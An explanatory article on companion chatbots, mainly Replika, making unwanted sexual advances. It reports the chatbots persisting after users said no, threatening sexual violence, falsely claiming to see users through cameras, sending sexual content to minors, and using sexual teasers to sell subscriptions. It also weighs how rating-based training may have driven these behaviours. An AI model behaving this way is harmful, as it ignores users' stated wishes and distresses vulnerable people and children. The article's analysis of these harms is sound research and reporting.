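# Unwanted sexual advances by companion chatbots such as Replika

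## What did Replika's users complain about in 2023?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product designed for an ongoing personal relationship with its user, as a friend, confidant or partner. Some users have reported unwanted sexual advances, meaning sexual or romantic content that the chatbot starts, or continues after a refusal, against the user's wishes. The best-documented case is Replika, an app that the San Francisco company Luka Inc. launched in 2017. Users had complained of advances for some time before Vice's *My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me*, an investigation by Samantha Cole, brought their complaints to a wide audience in January 2023. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority acted against the app and Luka removed much of its sexual content. The removal angered other users who had wanted that content and paid for it.

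### A friend, and for a fee a partner

Replika grew out of a memorial to Roman Mazurenko, a close friend of its founder, Eugenia Kuyda. After he died in a road accident, Kuyda fed his messages into a neural network, which could then write replies somewhat like his. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* dates that project to about a year before Replika's launch. Kuyda later told Vice that the app was originally meant to offer platonic companionship and reflect users' own thoughts back to them. According to *The Man of Your Dreams*, a 2023 magazine feature on people in relationships with their Replikas, the first version resembled a therapy app in which users messaged a cartoon egg and could pay extra for chats that Kuyda said clinical psychologists had designed. People also began using it for sex almost immediately.

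Luka marketed Replika as "the AI companion who cares. Always here to listen and talk ...", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The company listed the app under Health & Fitness in Apple's App Store, where it was among the category's top 50 apps when Cole was writing. A 2024 version of the store page, Luka's *Replika*, advertised help with tracking mood, learning coping skills and calming anxiety.

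Many people came to Replika for emotional support. Most of the regular users Cole interviewed said that it helped their mental health, including by helping them cope with social anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. One of them, Wil Onishi, a married man who had used the app for two years, said it had eased his depression and panic and made him value his wife more. Other users turned to it after a divorce or a bereavement, or because illness or disability isolated them. An unexpected sexual message is probably harder to dismiss from a wellness app than from a dating app, which is part of why the complaints were so bitter.

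Chatting with Replika was free, but free members could only have the chatbot as a "friend". Users who wanted a romantic partner had to subscribe to Replika Pro, which also gave them flirting, sexting and erotic roleplay, in which the user and chatbot act out sexual scenes in text. The subscription cost $69.99 a year, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023).

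The list of roles changed over the years. In January 2022 the British safeguarding service Our Safer Schools (2022) found four: friend, romantic, mentor and "see how it goes", a mixture of the other three. A later help page, Replika's *How do I change my relationship status*, lists a sister or brother instead of the mixture. In both lists, every role except "friend" required payment. The help page describes the friend setting as laid-back and casual, and the romantic one as opening the door to romantic conversations. It says that a setting "sets the tone" for the chats, but includes no promise that choosing "friend" rules anything out. Luka told an App Store reviewer who wanted sexual roleplay to be free for everyone that it had "moved" romantic roleplay to Pro, the paid version, so some free users had presumably had it before.

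Users could also mark a reply as "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive", or give it a thumbs up or down. The company told them that these reactions would teach the chatbot how to talk to them, so users who marked unwelcome messages as offensive had reason to expect fewer of them.

It is unclear how many Replika users paid. Luka gave Tong a figure of 2 million users in March 2023, of whom 250,000 paid. In July, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reported 2 million active users and 500,000 subscribers. *The Man of Your Dreams* reports that 5 percent of 2 million monthly users paid, or about 100,000. By all three counts, most users were on the free tier, where the chatbot was supposed to be a friend. The app has grown a great deal since. *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026) cites the company's count of more than 42 million registered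 users.

### What Cole found

Cole started with Replika's App Store reviews. The ratings were mostly positive, but she found dozens of one-star reviews from people who said the app hit on them too much, flirted too aggressively or sent sexual messages they wished they could turn off. "My ai sexually harassed me," one person wrote. Another said the chatbot told them it had pictures of them, and a reviewer who claimed to be a minor also described sexual messages. Many of the reviews were from that month, though according to Vice, users had been complaining for almost two years.

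One of the people she interviewed, L.C. Kent, had downloaded Replika in 2021 and liked to talk to it on bad days, when he wanted an audience for his darker jokes. Later, the chatbot claimed that it could see he was naked, that it was attracted to him, and that it was angry with him for having a boyfriend. Kent did not know that he could enter a direct command to make it stop. He told it openly that he was uncomfortable, thinking that this would teach it, but he remembers the messages getting worse, and he deleted the app.

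Cole's other main source asked to be called "S". She is a rape survivor who installed Replika because an advertisement presented it as a companion she could talk to without fear of judgement. At first it helped with her depression. Then, without warning, the chatbot told her that it wanted to commit sexual violence against her, and its messages turned aggressive. She found support in Replika's Reddit forum, opened a second, free account with a nonsexual companion, and tried to train the first chatbot to be kinder, which she says worked. Later she tried a sexual roleplay with it. The roleplay was gentle, and she valued it because she had never experienced anything like that.

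Kent's and S's attempts to correct the chatbot had opposite results, and two recollections are not enough to show whether persistence, the software version or luck made the difference.

Cole also tried the app herself for about a month. On the free tier, with the relationship set to "friend" by default, the chatbot flirted with her aggressively and proposed romantic roleplay several times. After she paid for Pro and changed the setting to "girlfriend", it sent her sexual images unprompted. When she asked for more, the chatbot said it would send them in a few minutes, but it sent nothing for hours and then a cartoon of a toad the next day.

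The first half of Cole's test, on the friend setting, is stronger evidence of unwanted advances because she had neither paid for romance nor chosen it. In the second half, she had bought the romantic tier and chosen "girlfriend", which signalled at least some interest in the kind of images the chatbot sent, and she went on to ask for others. Those images show that the chatbot took the initiative, but they are little evidence that it overrode her wishes.

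### How far the accounts can be trusted

The investigation is based on reviews, interviews and one reporter's use of the app. Cole quoted a few lines of chat but published no transcripts, and she gave no count more precise than "dozens". People with a grievance are more likely than contented users to write a one-star review or talk to a reporter. Luka and Kuyda did not answer her requests for comment, so the investigation lacks the company's side. Much of the later coverage added little. Jezebel and Futurism retold the stories of Cole's witnesses, though Futurism also looked at reviews from the preceding week and found users of the free version among those complaining.

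Older accounts are more useful as a check because their writers could not have taken the idea from Vice. Our Safer Schools had testers try the app a year earlier, and they received unprompted messages about inappropriate touching while in friend mode, although the organisation did not report how many testers there were or how often this happened. *I downloaded an infamously creepy A.I. bot app* (Taylor, 2022) describes a chat in friend mode about kidnapping, angels and the existence of God, with no advances, although Taylor knew of the complaints. So the friend setting did not reliably prevent advances, though some people used it without receiving any, and three informal tests cannot show how common the advances were.

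The essay *My Replika Keeps Hitting on Me* (2021) shows why the missing transcripts matter, because a one-line complaint doesn't let readers tell whether a chatbot misread a cue or kept making advances unprompted. The writer had reinstalled the app in March 2020, set the relationship to "friend" and named the chatbot Ada. She reports that before the trouble began, she had sent Ada a picture of her sourdough starter, called it "sticky and musty", and joked about rubbing it on the body. She wonders whether those words set the chatbot off, and they may well have, but they less easily explain what followed. Ada declared its love a few weeks later, suggested roleplay after she had turned it down, and, when she came back from a break of almost a year, started a guessing game about her clothes, including her underwear.

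The essay also supports Vice's "almost two years". The AI Incident Database, a public register of reported harms from AI systems, lists the essay and the Vice article as one incident, with an estimated year of 2021. That year is probably too late, because *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) reports complaints of this kind in Google Play reviews going back to Replika's 2017 release.

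### Wanted roleplay and unwanted advances

Several of the people who complained did not oppose sexual chatbots altogether. S told Cole that sexual content should remain possible for those who were interested, but that "it shouldn't be a default thing". Kent wanted the app to label clearly which interactions were sexual or might distress survivors, and to let people opt in to them, because he found it "nearly impossible to opt out". The writer of the 2021 essay accepted that other users might enjoy flirtatious messages or sexual play, but she had chosen "friend" because she did not enjoy them herself.

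Other users wanted romance or sex from the chatbot. One told Cole they had bought Pro only for roleplay and sexting. Tong interviewed Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver whose three-year relationship with his Replika had moved from friendship to romance to erotic roleplay, and who was devastated when the erotic roleplay disappeared. According to *The Man of Your Dreams*, most subscribers chose a romantic setting, and one woman in her fifties valued it as a safe way to explore intimacy. Some of the complaints in Vice came from this group and were not about harassment. Paying users found the chatbot's sexual selfies generic and badly made, or felt that the marketing demeaned something they cared about. Jezebel's retelling lists the selfies among the sexual content that free users received, but Onishi had told Cole that only Pro users could get them.

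The two kinds of content differ in whether the user wants them, though the words may be the same. For example, a chatbot might send the message "I keep thinking about kissing you." This is welcome to a user who has paid for the romantic partner setting and has just begun a scene about a date. It is an unwanted advance to a user who has left the setting on "friend" and has just written that he had a bad day at work. If the first user then replies that she is not in the mood and the chatbot sends the same line again, it becomes an unwanted advance for her too, even though her setting hasn't changed.

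The setting is a reasonable first guess at what a user wants, but a refusal has to override it. *The Man of Your Dreams* describes a real case. Margaret Skorupski, a woman in her sixties, had wanted a romantic companion and fell in love with her Replika, but its messages during roleplay grew violent, which she had not wanted and which frightened her. She eventually got rid of it with the help of a women's support group. A filter that judged messages by their wording alone could not sort these cases correctly, because it would have to either block the line about kissing, which the first user had paid for, or let the second user keep receiving it.

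For adults, whether sexual content is harmful depends on what the user asked for or refused, but this reasoning does not apply to minors. Sexual content sent to a child is harmful whatever the relationship setting, even if the child sought it out. Preventing it requires knowing the user's age, which the relationship setting does not show.

For adults, Kent and S wanted a rule close to the one Luka already advertised, in which friendship was the default and users chose and paid for romance. They complained that, in practice, Replika introduced romance without the user choosing it.

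## How common were the advances, and what form did they take?

Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University collected Replika's reviews from the Google Play Store and found 800 that complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot, far more than Cole's "dozens".

### From 154,315 reviews to 800

They began with 154,315 English reviews posted on the store's US version between September 2017 and October 2023, and removed 51,730 because of their length. Reviews of fewer than six tokens (words or pieces of words) gave too little context, and those of more than 68 would have cost too much to run through an OpenAI model. They then kept only the 35,105 reviews that a program for classifying sentiment labeled negative.

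The upper limit on review length is unfortunate because it excluded the reviews most likely to include what the user wrote before the advance and what happened after a refusal. Many of the remaining, shorter reviews lack these details.

The team decided which reviews counted using a definition of online sexual harassment drawn from earlier literature. It covers any unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform, through messages, images or other content, that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. The definition depends on how the recipient felt, regardless of what the sender meant. The threshold is fairly low, since the instructions to the OpenAI model gave "unsolicited flirting" as an example.

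Two people applied the definition to 500 reviews and agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.994, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then had two models label the same reviews. Agreement with the human labels, on a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.799 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.837 for GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed more closely but was much more expensive, so the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the full set. The human annotators read all 1,040 reviews it flagged and rejected 240, or 23 percent, leaving 800.

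Nobody checked the 34,065 reviews that the model had not flagged. The agreement scores suggest that it didn't miss very many, but the 500 test reviews were probably not typical. A kappa of 0.994 on 500 reviews means a single disagreement, and only if about a fifth of the reviews were relevant, compared with about 1 in 44 in the full set. If just 1 percent of the unflagged reviews were relevant, the model missed about 340 complaints.

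### What the reviewers described

Two researchers developed 13 codes for the content of the 800 reviews. They practised on successive samples until their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 1.0, and then one of them coded the rest. Seven of the codes describe what the chatbot did.

| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sexual behaviour | 177 | 22.1% |
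| Unwanted photo exchange | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual content used to sell subscriptions | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failed safety measures | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Inappropriate roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
| Unspecified | 317 | 39.6% |

The counts add up to 880 because a review could carry more than one code, so the total is not a number of people. One reviewer wrote that by the seventh message the chatbot claimed to have missed them and offered blurred lingerie pictures. This is both an early advance and an unwanted photo, and it is also a sales pitch if the pictures came with a request to subscribe.

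The reviews in the largest group were too vague to classify further. Of the other 483, 177 (37 percent) were complaints about persistence. Many of these reviewers had said "no" or "stop", marked down the chatbot's replies, or told it that they had a partner, and it carried on. But the category covers persistent inappropriate behaviour in general, so it also includes reviewers who wrote that the chatbot constantly asked for sex but didn't mention refusing. At most 177 of the 483 reviews therefore describe an advance that continued after a refusal.

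In the photo complaints, the chatbot sent sexual pictures or asked users for pictures of themselves. These complaints were especially common in the months before February 2023. The chatbot often sent a blurred picture with an offer of the paid plan, which several reviewers compared to prostitution. Not every complaint under the sales code describes an unwanted advance, though. One reviewer complained only about the business, objecting to paying about $100 for sexual conversation with an AI and accusing the developers of preying on lonely people.

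The 85 reports of failed safety measures are the most useful for the question of consent, because these users had indicated what they wanted in a way the app was supposed to recognise. Some had repeatedly marked replies down. Others had used the relationship setting, including one who picked "brother" to prevent advances and got them anyway. A few had paid for the romantic partner setting and still complained, in one case because the chatbot turned violent in roleplay, as Margaret Skorupski's had.

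The other six codes cover users' concerns and reactions. Thirty-nine reviewers were disappointed because they had wanted a platonic companion, and 24 wrote that sexual behaviour had spoiled the support they came for. Another 111 worried about privacy or about minors using the app. Some of the privacy worries arose because the chatbot claimed to be watching people through their cameras, much as Kent's had claimed to see him naked. The researchers think the model made these claims up.

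In 21 reviews, the writers identified themselves as minors, and they reported disgust more often than fear. This count includes only people who mentioned their age in a review, so it doesn't show how many minors received sexual messages. The larger figure of 111 doesn't show this either, because it combines adults' worries about children with adults' worries about surveillance.

### Why the complaint rate is not a harassment rate

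The 800 reviews are about 2.3 percent of the negative reviews and 0.5 percent of all those collected. The second figure is somewhat misleading because it includes 51,730 reviews that nobody searched. Among the 102,585 that passed the length filter, the share is 0.8 percent. That figure still counts every positive review as free of complaints, although some people give an app five stars and mention that it flirts too much.

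None of these percentages is the share of users who received unwanted advances. Suppose an app has 10,000 users and makes unwanted advances to 2,000 of them. Most delete the app or put up with the advances, and 20 complain about them in a negative review. If 980 other users write negative reviews about crashes and prices, 2 percent of negative reviews mention advances, though 20 percent of users received them. If the app had instead made advances to only 40 users and half of them had complained in a review, the figure would still be 2 percent, but only 0.4 percent of users would have been affected. Nobody can estimate the share of users affected from reviews without knowing how likely users who received advances, and users who didn't, are to post one.

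The reviews also leave out most of the conversation, so some of the 800 may describe a chatbot that misread a joke, as Ada may have done, or followed the user's lead. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their data are mainly complaints, which may overrepresent bad experiences, and that the reviews don't include users' age, gender or background.

They also plotted the complaints by month. The share ranged from zero to 2.97 percent. The paper dates this peak to December 2023, which must be a slip because the data end in October 2023. Its timeline puts the peak in December 2022, just before the press took up the story. If that date is right, the Vice article can't have caused the peak, which is a reason to take the complaints seriously. The graph's description refers only to "reviews", and if that means all reviews, the peak was nearly six times the average for the whole period.

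According to the paper's abstract, "users frequently experience unsolicited sexual advances". This is true of the 800 reviewers, but the researchers selected them because they had complained of such advances, so the data do not support the claim about Replika's users in general. The results section makes the more careful claim that the complaints never made up a major portion of the reviews. It would be fair to conclude that the complaints were a small minority of reviews in every month, continued for years, and rose sharply in late 2022.

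### Conversations that users posted

Screenshots partly solve this problem, because they show the user's words as well as the chatbot's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected six years of posts, ending in March 2023, from Replika's main Reddit forum. They used software to read the text in the images, which gave them 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000 by hand for harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and GPT-4o coded the rest.

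The team classified 1,678 of 10,314 harmful instances (16.3 percent) as sexual misconduct, the second most common category after false or misleading information. The main criterion is stricter than the Drexel one because the user must have expressed discomfort, refused or asked the chatbot to stop. In one example, which the team paraphrased, the chatbot described grabbing and kissing the user, the user told it to stop, and it asked whether it should stop. However, the category also includes sexual conversations involving minors and messages that made light of unethical sexual practices, so there must have been fewer than 1,678 unwanted advances to adults.

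That total is about 4.7 percent of the dataset. It is no better than the Drexel figures as an estimate of how many users were affected, because people tend to post the conversations that amused, moved or upset them. GPT-4o may also have labeled too many items as harmful. It labeled 29.3 percent of the full set that way, whereas human coders found harm in 454 of a random sample of 2,000 items, or 22.7 percent, which should be closer to the true rate.

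Zhang and colleagues mostly add detail about the form of the advances. They separate harmful behaviour that the chatbot started from behaviour that the user started and the chatbot joined or encouraged. They also report that sexual misconduct often arose in roleplay. A user may have started a roleplay without wanting it to become sexual, and a short excerpt can easily leave out the point where it did.

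### Other companion apps

Users of other companion chatbots have made similar complaints. *Technically Love* (2026) examines 3,292 Reddit posts about romance with AI companions, mostly from forums for Replika and Character.AI, a service where users create characters for others to chat with. Many posters reported unsolicited or exaggerated sexual advances, even though they were already interested in romance with a chatbot. Others complained that their companion had lost interest in sex. The paper classes 665 posts (20.2 percent) under risky and undesired behaviour, but this category also includes memory failures and incoherent replies, so the figure is not a rate of sexual advances. One poster was alarmed when a character turned sexually threatening and wondered, quite plausibly, whether giving it the trait "possessive" had caused this.

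On Character.AI, complaints about too little sex seem to outnumber complaints about too much. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,078 Reddit posts about the service for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. A small group of users described characters that steered conversations into romance or sex, sometimes in scenes meant to be wholesome, and one user posted a conversation with a warning for survivors of sexual assault. But it was "far more common" for users to be frustrated by a lack of sexual behaviour. The service had been filtering sexual replies, so this frustration may show that the filters blocked content users wanted. It does not show what the characters would do without filters.

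It is also harder to tell which advances are unwanted there. Of the 1,468 most popular character descriptions the team examined, 63 percent set up an intimate relationship, and some describe the character as violent or as having a crush on the user. Someone who opens a chat with a character written as a jealous lover has less reason to be surprised by an advance than someone who left Replika's relationship setting on "friend".

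Two teams tested apps themselves, so their results don't depend on which users choose to complain. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) tested 30 apps in December 2025, including Replika and Character.AI. They sent each companion the same nine messages, some chosen to draw out sexual content, and didn't pay for anything. Only one app, Chai, sent anything sexually explicit. On an iPhone, it tried to do so unprompted, right after the first message, "Hi", though the team inferred this from a demand to confirm the user's age. On an Android phone, it did so only when prompted by the fifth message, which asked for "something sexy".

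In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular apps in November 2025, before and after paying for a subscription. They recorded 32 instances of erotica or sexual objectification, 24 of them in Linky and none in Replika. Linky sent unrequested sexual messages and promoted them through phone notifications. But Linky also lets users write to one another, and the team could not always tell whether a person or an AI had written the messages.

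These results are somewhat reassuring, because most of the apps did not send explicit messages to a new user who had barely spoken to them. But nine messages are too few to test whether a companion keeps going after several refusals, and Brigham's team counted explicit messages, so it would have missed ordinary flirting. Cole's month with Replika was a longer test than either, but much less systematic.

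In tests by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative (ParentsTogether Action, 2025), adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters and logged 669 harmful interactions of all kinds. Nearly 300 were romantic or sexual, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots*. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* reports that the testers sometimes pushed boundaries on purpose, but that in some cases the characters made advances unprompted. The total therefore doesn't measure how often the chatbots initiated these interactions. This matters less for children's accounts, because the chatbot should have refused regardless of who started it.

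In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, two of the Drexel researchers and a colleague studied young people's own accounts of companion chatbots (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a model had classified as probably relevant to teenagers, but did not verify anyone's age. Several posts described companions that abandoned a non-romantic role the user had given them and became sexual, and some described companions that continued after the user told them to stop. The Replika reviews show the same pattern, but the paper does not count how many posts described it.

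### Is "harassment" the right word?

Namvarpour and colleagues propose the term "AI-induced sexual harassment". They define it as unwanted and inappropriate sexual behaviour by an AI system that creates a hostile digital environment, violates users' boundaries or causes emotional distress. It has three forms, which they adapt from a 1995 paper by Louise Fitzgerald, Michele Gelfand and Fritz Drasgow on measuring sexual harassment between people:

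- Gender harassment is content that reinforces harmful stereotypes, objectifies people or is otherwise sexually inappropriate.
- Unwanted sexual attention is starting a sexually explicit conversation, or persisting with one after the user objects.
- Sexual coercion is pressure to take part in explicit interactions, for instance through a paywall or a roleplay that will not end.

The evidence for the three types of harassment is uneven. The complaints about persistence and photos fit unwanted sexual attention well, but none of the 13 codes counts gender harassment separately. The evidence for coercion is largely the sales pitches, which are a weak match for coercion by a person. A manager who demands sex in return for a promotion can punish a refusal, but a Replika user who ignores a blurred photo loses only the photo. The paper argues that someone who relies on the app for emotional support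 may have to endure the advances to keep that support, and likens this to "quid pro quo" harassment at work. Some users do face this problem, but it comes from their dependence on the app and can arise without the chatbot threatening to withdraw anything.

A more basic objection is that harassment seems to require intent, and a chatbot has none. The paper is not quite consistent on this. Its review of earlier research describes online sexual harassment as involving "intentional behaviours", but its definition for selecting reviews leaves intent out. It accepts that the AI case differs in intent, agency and accountability, and attributes the chatbot's behaviour to flawed training data and design failures. It argues that harassment is no less distressing when it comes from a chatbot, and that one system can harass thousands of people at once. It concludes that harassment by chatbots should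 be taken as seriously as harassment by people.

This is a good answer if "harassment" describes what happens to the user. The threats S received could frighten her whether or not she believed the chatbot had intentions. The word works less well for assigning blame, because calling Replika a harasser could shift blame from the company to the chatbot. Kieserman and colleagues point to earlier research showing that public discussion sometimes did this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for offensive posts. Namvarpour's team try to prevent this by holding developers responsible, and many of the reviewers they studied blamed Luka directly.

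Martone (2025), in *Written Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone*, told a subcommittee hearing on the harms of chatbots that "Increasingly, AI is engaging in sexual harassment", and linked to the Drexel paper. The paper can support the term "sexual harassment", with the qualifications above, but it can't support "increasingly". Its data stop in October 2023 and cover only one app, whose complaints had by then fallen from their peak.

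## Why would a chatbot make advances that nobody asked for?

A chatbot has no desires of its own, so an unwanted advance must result from how its maker trained it, sold it or let users control it. Other users' ratings, changes of language model and Luka's interest in selling subscriptions could each explain why Replika began flirting with users uninvited. Weak controls could explain why it continued after they refused. These causes could all have contributed, and some probably made each other worse.

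### Learning from other users

One reviewer in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues wrote that if the chatbot learned from its conversations, "people have changed this AI into a big pervert". Cole similarly suggested in Vice that chatbots often learn from how all their users treat them.

Luka trained Replika on its users' ratings. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision on Replika by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, summarises a May 2023 letter in which Luka explained the process to the authority. Luka collected users' reactions to single messages (such as "love" or "offensive"), their feedback on conversations ("happy", "neutral" or "sad"), and snippets of chat for context. It removed names and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets, and used the result to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. So if many people loved a flirtatious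 reply, the model could become more likely to flirt with everyone, including people who had never flirted with it.

In a hypothetical example, an app tries two replies to "I had a long day" on the same 100 users. The flirtatious reply gets 25 "love" reactions and 10 "offensive" ones, a net score of +15. The neutral reply gets 12 "love" reactions and 1 "offensive" one, a net score of +11. If the app picks the reply with the higher score, it will flirt with all 100 users, including the 10 who objected and the 65 who didn't react.

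Now suppose the app stops sending flirtatious replies to anyone who marks one as offensive. The 10 users who objected get the neutral reply, and the other 90 still get the flirtatious one. If everyone reacts as before, the app keeps its 25 "loves" and loses the 10 "offensive" marks, so its score rises to at least +24, even if the one person who disliked the neutral reply is among the 10. But each of the 10 has still received one unwanted advance, and the 65 silent users keep receiving advances, which some of them may also dislike.

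The result also depends on what the system maximises. In a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Denis Fedorenko named the share of upvotes as the target for Replika's model. If "love" counts as an upvote and "offensive" as a downvote, the neutral reply in the example would score higher, with 12 upvotes out of 13 votes (92 percent) against 25 out of 35 (71 percent) for the flirtatious one. But the team also fine-tuned its model on past replies that had received upvotes, and a training set made that way would contain the flirtatious reply 25 times and the neutral one 12 times. The same votes can therefore push a chatbot towards flirting or away from it. The full objective that Luka used in late 2022, when the complaints peaked, is not public.

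There is some evidence that users' ratings changed Replika's style. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a podcast interview from February 2023, Kuyda said the chatbot's replies had become too brief because Luka had trained it too much on users' feedback. "They tend to like shorter, sweeter messages," she said. This does not show that feedback made the chatbot more sexual. When the interviewer asked whether users who wanted sex were changing the chatbot's behaviour for others through this kind of feedback, Kuyda neither confirmed nor denied it, answering that one app could not serve both groups well.

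Kuyda estimated that about 40 percent of users wanted a romantic partner, and said that many people sent thousands of messages a day. If the heaviest users also rated the most replies, a minority could have supplied most of the ratings, but it is unclear whether romantic users did rate more. Namvarpour and colleagues worry about a different skew, citing research that found Replika's main users to be young men, who are more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. However, *The Man of Your Dreams* reports that half of the app's users are women.

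The invented example leaves out that a language model responds to the conversation, so it could learn from the same votes to flirt only with people who flirt. In an undated blog post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, Replika reported that its better models tended to draw fewer "offensive" marks. Seeking approval therefore doesn't seem to have made the chatbot more offensive overall, although unwanted flirting could have risen even as the total fell. The company also conceded that upvotes could teach the model to agree too much with users. A model that agrees too readily should accept a "no", so ratings better explain why advances began than why they continued.

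Other companies have trained companion chatbots to keep users coming back. Chai Research reported in 2023 that training on human feedback had raised user retention by more than 30 percent. Chai was the only app that sent explicit messages in the 2025 tests by Brigham's team, but this does not show that the training caused them. Unwanted advances drive some users away, so training for retention could reduce them, unless users who enjoy advances stay long enough to make up for the loss. Kuyda denied pursuing engagement at all. She told the podcast that Luka had never tried to increase the number of messages, and she told *The Man of Your Dreams* that Luka trained its models "to optimize for happiness".

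### Changes of model

In Replika's early days, most of its replies came from scripts or from a stock of prewritten answers. According to Kuyda, 10 percent of replies were newly generated then, and 90 percent were by February 2023. Staff can read a script before they release it, but they can't read everything a generative model might write. Such a model continues a text in ways that its training data make likely, and Luka's data included conversations from Twitter, where people flirt.

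Luka said that it filtered harmful material out of these data. According to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*, the Drexel team claimed that this vetting fell severely short. But the team studied reviews and did not examine the training data, so it could not tell whether the vetting was at fault.

The study does include a timeline of changes to the app, which it compares with the share of reviews that complained.

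| Date | Change | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Replika launches with mostly scripted replies | Begin |
| March to June 2020 | Luka adopts GPT-2, then gets early access to GPT-3 | Rise |
| January to August 2021 | Luka drops GPT-3 and moves to its own fine-tuned GPT-2 | May have risen further because of the move |
| About September 2022 | Selfies arrive, with erotic ones only for female avatars | Surge |
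| December 2022 | Erotic selfies arrive for male avatars | Peak |
| February 2023 | Luka restricts sexual content | Fall |

In 2021, Replika moved from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-2, the company's older and much smaller language model. Fedorenko said the reasons were cost, the lack of direct access to GPT-3 for experiments, and the need to comply with OpenAI's terms of use. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* suggests that OpenAI's restrictions on sexual content may have played a part, but Fedorenko did not say which terms he meant, so this is a guess. If it is right, the move removed an outside limit on what the chatbot could write, and the timing fits Vice's report in January 2023 that users had been complaining for almost two years.

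The model changes explain the beginning and the peak of the complaints less well. The first complaints date from 2017, before any of these models. According to The Decoder, Kuyda said users began turning to romance around 2018, when Luka developed an earlier generative system called CakeChat. The peak came almost two years after Luka dropped GPT-3, and the Drexel timeline shows no new base model in the 16 months before it. But Luka kept fine-tuning the model it had, so the chatbot's behaviour could have changed a good deal in that time.

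### Selling romance

Free users could have Replika only as a friend, so Luka had a commercial reason to show them what a subscription would add. Replika sent them blurred pictures with an offer to subscribe. A language model might produce a flirtatious sentence by accident, but it would not attach a subscription offer to a picture by accident. Cole reported that one user had traced the selfies to a database of illustrations with entries for skin colour and pose, so somebody had prepared them. Kuyda told Tong that the company had run a short experiment with sending users "hot selfies", which she did not consider sexual because the chatbots were not fully naked. There is therefore little doubt that Luka chose to send the pictures.

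It is harder to say whether Luka also wanted the flirtatious messages. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model, and that the company put more emphasis on such content once it realised it could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. She said users discovered that the generative models would produce sexual content, and that Luka's first reaction, around 2018, was to disallow it. By her account, the company relented after hearing from people who were disabled, bereaved or unhappy in their relationships. She told the podcast that this was well before the app made any money.

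Rodichev had worked at Replika for seven years and was in a position to know, but by then he ran another chatbot company, Ex-human, and Kuyda had her own company to defend. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kuyda mostly describes how the sexual use began and Rodichev describes what the company did with it later. Users do sexualise chatbots without encouragement. The company behind Kuki, a chatbot designed to deflect such advances, told Tong that a quarter of the more than one billion messages Kuki had received were sexual or romantic.

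Kuyda's position is weakest on advertising. In February 2023 she told the podcast that Luka had never promoted the app as anything sexual. In March she conceded to Tong that it had briefly run ads for "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures. A company representative told PC Gamer that one ad about romance had run for less than two weeks and would not run again. The magazine's reporter thought this understated the number and reach of the ads, having noticed a campaign in late 2022 that offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay" in several meme formats. Luka evidently went on selling romance after distancing itself from the practice, since Namvarpour and colleagues later found Replika ads from the summer of 2024 in Facebook's public ad library that promoted flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies.

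Sexual advertising could increase unwanted advances even if nobody at Luka intended it to. The ads attract people who want a sexual chatbot, those people upvote flirtatious replies, and the upvotes train the model that everyone uses.

Luka told the Garante that putting romantic content behind a paywall was one way it controlled inappropriate content. But a teaser can only sell that content if free users see it, so they saw it whether they were interested or not. The paywall could also interfere with ordinary support. According to the Drexel paper, a simple keyword filter flagged sexual topics as premium content, and one reviewer complained that they couldn't even mention a personal problem that was "somewhat sexual".

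Sales can't fully explain the advances, because subscribers who had chosen the sibling or mentor setting had already paid and still received them. Kuyda also said that restricting sexual content had reduced revenue only slightly, and that Luka could have made far more money by turning Replika into an adult app. This is her own estimate, but it is a fair point against the idea that Luka did whatever sold best.

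### Why the timing does not settle it

The surge in complaints around September 2022, when the app introduced selfies, is the best evidence for the sales explanation. But the sexual advertising ran in the same year and probably changed who used the app and how they rated its replies. A blurred picture with a price on it is also easier to recognise and complain about than a suggestive sentence, so complaints may have risen faster than advances.

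The selfie release dates are a little uncertain. Namvarpour and colleagues took them from a log that users had compiled. According to the log, erotic selfies for male avatars arrived in December 2022, but Cole, writing in January, could not get any from a male Replika and reported that other users had noticed the lack. Luka may have released them to some users first. Even if the two release dates were reliable, one could not check whether complaints rose earlier among people with female avatars, because the reviews do not record which avatar a person had.

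Complaints fell after February 2023, the month Luka restricted erotic roleplay and disabled sexual pictures. Luka was also preparing to move its users to much larger models at the time. Any of these changes could have reduced the complaints, and a monthly count cannot separate their effects.

### Why refusing did not work

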